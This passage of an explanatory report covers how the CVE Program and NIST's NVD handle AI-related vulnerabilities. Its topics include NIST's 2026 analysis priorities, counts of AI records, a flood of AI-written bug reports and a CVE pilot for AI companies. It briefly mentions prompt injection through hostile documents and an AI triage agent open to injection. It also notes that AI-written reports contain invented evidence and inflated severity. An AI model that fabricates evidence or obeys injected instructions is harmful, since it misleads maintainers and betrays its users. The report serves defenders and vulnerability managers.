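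These arguments mostly concern different stages of the process, so it makes sense to use one reporting form but keep the records separate. Reporters would benefit from a single place to start. Administrators use CVE to find out which products to update, and thousands of entries about biased or false answers would make that harder. The flaws that CVE leaves out still need a widely used public list, as Cattell and colleagues proposed. AVID comes closest, but developers and regulators have no shared practice of citing its entries. Two researchers who report the same biased model to different databases may therefore get different numbers for it, and its developer may never connect the reports.

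## What happens after publication, and how well AI flaws are covered

Few customers read CVE Records on the CVE Program's website. CISA and NIST add data to the records, security tools compare them with lists of installed software, and someone at each company decides whether to act on the alerts. A record about an AI product can be missed at any of these steps, and since April 2026 NIST has analysed a smaller share of new records.

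### From the CVE list to a decision to patch

CISA adds its SSVC ratings through a project called Vulnrichment. CISA's ratings for Amazon's Strands flaw appeared within 15 minutes of the record, while those for Context7 took about 21 hours and those for GitLab almost 34, according to the copies of the records at GCVE. In 2025, CISA said it wanted to expand Vulnrichment and the role of Authorized Data Publishers, the organisations that may add to other CNAs' records.

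A new record also reaches the NVD, typically within an hour, according to NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*. If NIST selects it for analysis, an analyst adds a weakness type, a CVSS score if the record has none, and the names of the affected products in Common Platform Enumeration (CPE), a standard format that software can read. A colleague checks the result before NIST publishes it.

Many scanners depend on the CPE names, which they compare with the software they find on a company's computers. A package URL can serve the same purpose for open-source software. If a record has neither, the scanner's maker has to work out which product it covers. The table shows what the CNAs supplied for four products.

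| Product | CPE name | Package URL |
|---|---|---|
| GitLab | Yes | No |
| Amazon Strands Agents Tools | Yes | No |
| MoviePilot | No | Yes |
| Context7 | No | No |

A tool that looks for Context7 can use only the product's name and a misspelled supplier name. Tom Alrich, who leads an OWASP group on package URLs for commercial software, told Starks that a "huge and growing percentage" of new records have no machine-readable identifier. He considers this the program's most important problem. The problem is worse for AI libraries, because a customer's scanner may find Example Assistant on a computer without detecting the framework inside it.

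Once an alert arrives, the best reason to fix a flaw quickly is evidence that attackers are using it. Trent (2026) reported in *Security Check-in Quick Hits* that CISA added four flaws to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities on 20 November 2026 and gave federal agencies until 23 November to deal with them. Three had CVSS scores of 9.8, but the fourth, in SAP's NetWeaver portal, scored only 6.5. A company that fixed only "high" and "critical" vulnerabilities would have left it unfixed. None of the four was in an AI product.

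CISA recorded no known exploitation for the GitLab, Strands and Context7 flaws either, so a company that ranks flaws by known exploitation would rank all three low. That ranking may be right, though victims of a hidden-text attack may never notice it.

Two speakers at a CVE Program forum in July 2026 gave companies different advice on responding to a published CVE Record. Ray Carney of Tenable, which makes scanners, said that a record establishes only that a vulnerability exists, so a company deciding what to fix first also needs to know whether attackers are using it and whether they can reach the affected system. Chris Nims of Capital One, a bank, objected that engineers can spend longer answering those questions than fixing the vulnerability. According to the CVE Program's notes, about 80% of the AI-written fixes he discussed needed no changes, though people still reviewed them.

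For a law firm with Example Assistant 3.4.1, Nims's approach makes more sense, because installing version 3.4.2 takes less time than debating whether to install it. Carney's questions matter when the only remedy is to switch off a feature the lawyers use every day. The firm then needs to know whether the assistant reads documents from strangers and which files it can open.

### NIST's new priorities for the NVD

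Until 15 April 2026, NIST aimed to analyse every CVE Record. In *NIST Updates NVD Operations to Address Record CVE Growth*, NIST (2026) announced that it would now give priority to three groups:

- vulnerabilities in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, which it aims to analyse within one business day
- vulnerabilities in software that the federal government uses
- vulnerabilities in "critical software", as defined under a 2021 executive order on cybersecurity

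Everything else still appears in the NVD, but with the lowest priority and no scheduled analysis. NIST analysed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but the CVE Program published 48,171. Submissions in the first quarter of 2026 were almost a third higher than a year earlier. NIST's Harold Booth told a conference that day that "our ability to keep up is just not there", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

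NIST also stopped trying to clear the backlog that had built up since early 2024. It moved all unanalysed records that entered the NVD before 1 March 2026 to a category called "Not Scheduled". NIST didn't give the number of records in its announcement, but figures from the NVD's public dashboard suggest about 29,000. Rants of a deranged squirrel's *NVD Gives Up* (2026) compared the dashboard's figures from before and after the change. The number of records awaiting analysis fell by 29,240, from 32,495 to 3,255. The "Not Scheduled" category grew by almost the same number, 29,209, to 123,755.

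The other 94,546 of the 123,755 records were already in an older category, "Deferred". NIST planned to move the records it had deferred in 2025 to "Modified After Enrichment", which implies that its analysts had examined them at least once, so the full 123,755 should not be counted as unanalysed. It was doing this in batches, which probably explains why the unscheduled total fell by 19,969 the next day. The blog's author noticed the fall but could find no reason for it.

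Rising numbers only partly explain the backlog. Daily Security Review's *NIST Inspector General* reports that an inspector general found NIST and CISA had hired the same contractor to do identical work, wasting an estimated $200,000.

### What the change means for AI libraries

NIST's announcement doesn't mention AI software, so an AI library has to qualify under one of the three general priorities. Few are likely to qualify through known exploitation. A framework as popular as PyTorch should qualify through federal use, provided NIST knows that an agency runs it. *NVD Gives Up* expresses doubt that NIST or even the agencies have a complete list of the software in federal use.

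The definition of critical software is broad. It includes software that runs with elevated privileges, has direct or privileged access to computing or network resources, or controls access to data, as well as software that depends directly on a component with any of these attributes. A literal reading would cover an agent that runs commands on a user's computer, and perhaps PyTorch. But if NIST read the definition that broadly, most software would be critical, and giving it priority would make little difference.

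A small project such as MCP Calculate Server probably has no priority for NVD analysis. In the project's CVE Record, GitHub entered the affected versions in a way that tools can misread. An NVD analyst would normally enter the range correctly when listing the affected products. Without that analysis, the mistake remains until GitHub corrects it or a scanner's maker notices it.

Anyone can email NIST to request analysis of a particular record, and NIST will do it "as resources allow". This is little help to customers who don't know which libraries their AI products contain. The supplier is better placed to ask, because it knows what it used to build the product.

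NIST also no longer routinely scores a vulnerability that the CNA has already scored, so customers can no longer count on an independent severity score. An analyst who notices an unjustified score can still replace it. The two scores can differ, as when the NVD scored the EchoLeak flaw 1.8 points lower than Microsoft did. Independent scores were especially useful for AI flaws because CNAs score those flaws inconsistently.

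Critics also object to the first priority. CISA's catalogue contained 1,559 exploited vulnerabilities in April, while the security company Flashpoint had recorded more than 7,000, according to the blog Rants of a deranged squirrel. More than 800 exploited vulnerabilities had no CVE ID. The blog's author has worked in commercial vulnerability intelligence, whose products compete with the NVD, but the gap is large enough to matter even if Flashpoint accepts weaker evidence than CISA does.

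The new priorities may not be permanent. In August, NIST asked the public for advice by 13 October on modernising the NVD and using AI (Beardsley, *Simmering in the hot alphabet soup of vuln management*, todb, 2026). *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, a response by Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek, proposes four structural changes to the wider CVE system.

### How many CVE Records concern AI?

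The CVE record format has no standard tag for AI, so anyone counting AI-related records has to infer the subject from the text or the weakness type. The counts range from a handful to thousands.

| Count | What it includes | Period | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maugeri, all AI-relevant | Attacks on AI and ordinary flaws in AI software | 2021–2025 | About 2,000 |
| Maugeri, adversarial AI only | Attacks on AI | 2021–2025 | About 670 |
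| Fluency Security | A narrow selection of "AI-related" IDs | 2024 and part of 2025 | 17 |
| GCVE | Records filed under CWE-1427 | Up to mid-October 2026 | 19 |

Maugeri's system of AI agents classified about 1.05% of roughly 128,000 records as "AI supply chain", which covers traditional vulnerabilities in the software behind AI products. It classified about 0.52% as "adversarial AI", which covers attacks on AI itself.

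The system then matched the adversarial records to NIST's classification of attacks on machine learning. Some types of attack were underrepresented, and records with adversarial implications only became more common from 2024. Both findings could reflect what researchers choose to look for. A type of attack may be rare in CVE because it is rare in practice, few people test for it, or CNAs reject the reports.

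Maugeri's summary of the results gives no error rate for the classifier, which is a serious gap when the category of interest is so small. If the classifier had wrongly labelled 0.5% of the roughly 126,000 unrelated records as adversarial, it would have produced about 630 false matches, almost as many as the 670 it reported. It may also have missed AI flaws that were described too vaguely to recognise. Maugeri recommends adding the full text of suppliers' advisories and using more advanced models.

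Obinna Okeke of Bowling Green State University found that language models are better at recognising vulnerable code than at choosing the right CWE entry for it. They often pick the correct family of weaknesses but the wrong weakness within it. Okeke tested a different task from Maugeri's and relied on existing CWE labels that may be wrong, but the finding suggests that a model could easily confuse prompt injection with another kind of command injection.

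The count of 19 records under CWE-1427 is far more certain, but it covers something much narrower. It undercounts prompt injection, partly because CNAs could not use the entry before MITRE created it, and MITRE's older advice was to file most prompt injection under CWE-77. Many CNAs still choose a broader entry or one for the result of the attack. The count omits EchoLeak, one of the best-known prompt injections, because Microsoft filed it under CWE-74. A CNA may also publish a record without any CWE entry, or publish no record because the flaw was in a hosted service.

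The number is rising quickly from this low base. At least ten of the 19 records date from May 2026 or later, and Amazon added another in November for Kiro Web. The rise could mean that researchers are finding more prompt injections, or just that CNAs are getting used to the entry. The count can also be too high, since IBM used CWE-1427 in December for a flaw that didn't involve a language model.

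If the adversarial share had stayed at Maugeri's 0.52%, the 67,000 records published by mid-September 2026 would have included about 350 attacks on AI. Only some of those would be prompt injections, but the comparison makes it unlikely that a search for CWE-1427 finds most prompt injections. A security team that wants to follow AI flaws should also search for the names of its own AI products and libraries.

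### More than 100,000 records in a year

In 2026, the number of CVE Records passed successive forecasts. FIRST's February forecast was 59,427, with realistic scenarios above 100,000, though news reports usually gave the forecast as 50,000. Gamblin of Cisco expected 70,135.

| Forecast or count | Date | Records for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FIRST's forecast | February | 59,427 |
| Gamblin's forecast | By mid-April | 70,135 |
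| Published so far | 18 September | More than 67,000 |
| CVEForecast.org's forecast | September | 96,000 |
| Published so far | 18 November | More than 100,000 |

The September figures come from Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*, and the November count comes from Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*. If both counts measure the same thing, the program published about 257 records a day until mid-September and at least 500 a day over the next two months. Part of that increase may come from differences in counting, but the total for 2026 is already more than twice the 48,171 records published in 2025.

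AI probably explains much of the growth in published CVE Records. Infosecurity Magazine pointed out that the early forecasts did not account for Claude Mythos and similar models. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) reports that notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in June, roughly 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos. The increase in severe vulnerabilities suggests that the growth isn't just in trivial reports. But the number of CNAs has also grown, which would increase the number of records even without AI.

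Most of these vulnerabilities are in conventional software. They affect the disclosure of AI flaws because the same people handle both.

### Complaints about AI-written reports

In a live poll at the forum on 30 July, 49% of participants said they received and checked reports, and 44% said they assigned IDs or published records. Some had seen the number of reports increase tenfold or more. Participants complained of duplicates, false alarms, invented evidence and inflated severity, and several mentioned burnout. The organisers called the poll a trial run, and people with a growing workload were probably more likely to attend, so the answers don't show how common these problems are.

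Participants said that bad reports had also become harder to recognise, because obvious nonsense was disappearing and false reports now often looked professional. Stig Palmquist, who works with open-source Perl software, added that AI-written reports can be so long that they hide a real finding. Ken Williams of Broadcom described outsiders reporting vulnerabilities that a company had found itself months earlier.

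Gamblin argued at the forum that talk of an "apocalypse" does more harm than the numbers. In his view, CVE exists to name vulnerabilities, and the list is growing partly because more organisations are reporting what previously went unrecorded. Only a small fraction of the records need urgent action. Robert Hansen of Rude Evidence said that disclosures are growing much faster than the number of vulnerabilities that attackers use. Ben Edwards of Empirical Security saw signs of recent growth in CNAs' publication figures, but warned against relying on anecdotes. He pointed out that a person still has to check a finding before it becomes a CVE Record.

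These arguments answer the fear that customers are in much greater danger, but they answer the complaint about workload less fully, because maintainers have to read false reports before rejecting them, even if customers never hear of them. Edwards's point strengthens that complaint, since the human check that keeps the CVE list accurate is also the step with the longest queue.

AI helped participants write descriptions, reproduce attacks and find the right contact at a supplier. Researchers were generally happier with the results than open-source maintainers, who said it saved them little manual work. A few people said the quality of reports had recently improved, though their backlog was still growing.

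The researcher who found the leak in Example Assistant has to convince readers who have learned to be suspicious, and a prompt injection that sometimes fails can easily look like another false report. Palmquist asked for the minimum a maintainer needs to understand and reproduce the problem, so the researcher could put the hostile document, the steps and the success rate on the first page, and attach the logs and variations separately.

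Some recipients use AI to sort the reports, but Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA warned that models can misjudge a report, fail without warning or be manipulated. For example, the nnU-Net project's AI agent for sorting bug reports was vulnerable to prompt injection. Galinkin also said that models may assess severity better if they rate each CVSS metric separately instead of choosing a score directly.

Jessy Ayala of the University of California, Irvine, presented a more limited tool called MINT. It checks whether the files and functions in a report exist, compares the report with the project's own security policy, and writes a summary for a person to review. These checks should catch invented evidence, but they would be less useful for the hostile document, which works through a model's behaviour and need not refer to any function in the code.

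### The pilot for frontier AI companies

The CVE Program's main response to AI companies that find vulnerabilities in bulk is a pilot that lets them become CNAs for those findings. The vulnerabilities could be in another supplier's AI framework or in an operating system.

Before a participating company publishes a finding from its model, the CVE Program requires reproducible evidence and validation by a person. The record must have a complete weakness type and identify the product by its repository or download page. The company should propose a fix where feasible, unless the maintainer has said that such proposals are unwelcome, and it must answer reasonable questions about alternatives. These requirements are stricter than the rules for ordinary CNAs, which don't require a person to check each finding.

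Before assigning an ID, the company also has to find out whether another CNA has a better claim.

| Situation | What the AI company must do |
|---|---|
| The supplier is a CNA, or the program's partner list names it under another CNA | Leave the assignment to that CNA |
| The product's security policy names a CNA | Work with that CNA, unless restrictive terms make this impossible |
| The supplier is not a CNA | Tell the supplier that it can use any CNA it likes, and assign an ID only if no CNA has done so after 72 hours |

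Deferring strictly to supplier CNAs prevents duplicate IDs but gives those suppliers a lot of power. Suppose an AI company's model finds the leak in Example Assistant, and Example Office Software is a CNA that refuses to assign an ID. The AI company is not allowed to assign one itself. Like an independent researcher without CNA status, it would have to use the ordinary dispute procedure or go to a CNA of last resort.

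The 72-hour period differs from the ordinary deadlines for public vulnerabilities because it applies to a flaw that may still be private. Under the pilot's text, the company can "assign and publish" afterwards, which, taken alone, would let it publish three days after first writing to a volunteer maintainer. But the pilot also requires the company to notify suppliers before disclosure, keep a documented process for coordinated disclosure and avoid exposing users to unfixed flaws where it can. The sensible reading is that the company may assign the ID after 72 hours but should publish the record only when the embargo ends. The program could prevent misunderstandings by stating this explicitly.

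The requirement for a documented process mentions only medium- and high-severity vulnerabilities. This looks like an oversight, since the program is very unlikely to have meant to exempt critical ones.

Human validation also limits how quickly the pilot can add records, and at least one AI company has chosen a faster route for some of its findings. In October, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that Anthropic's OSS Scanner sends reports without human review to open-source projects that opt in. This doesn't conflict with the pilot, because a private report is not a CVE Record and the maintainers have agreed to check the reports. It would work poorly for projects whose maintainers are already overwhelmed.

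The pilot could partly make up for NIST's withdrawal, since its records should already include a weakness type and an identifiable product. It recommends that companies test critical software first, which is also one of NIST's priorities. However, it recommends other targets too, including products whose suppliers are not CNAs or don't respond to reports. Many small AI libraries probably have suppliers that are not CNAs, so the pilot might cover some that the NVD leaves unanalysed.

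The CVE Program does not appear to have named any participants in the pilot or published any results by early December 2026. The ENISA expert quoted by Infosecurity Magazine called Anthropic only a potential CNA. When the Board discussed the pilot on 19 August, it was still dealing with questions from the CVE community about its purpose and terminology. According to the CVE Program's minutes, the Board confirmed that participants must work within the existing rules and scopes. It also decided to set up a small group to examine scope, duplicates and credit for vulnerabilities found with AI.

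The pilot will run for six months and end with a review of its results, risks, workload and value to people who use CVE data. The program may then extend, change or end the pilot. The review could usefully measure how often CNAs have to correct records after publication, a metric suggested in CISA's September plan for the CVE Program. CISA set no targets for this metric, as Mascellino noted. The reviewers would also need the correction rate for ordinary CNAs, because a low rate means little without a comparison.
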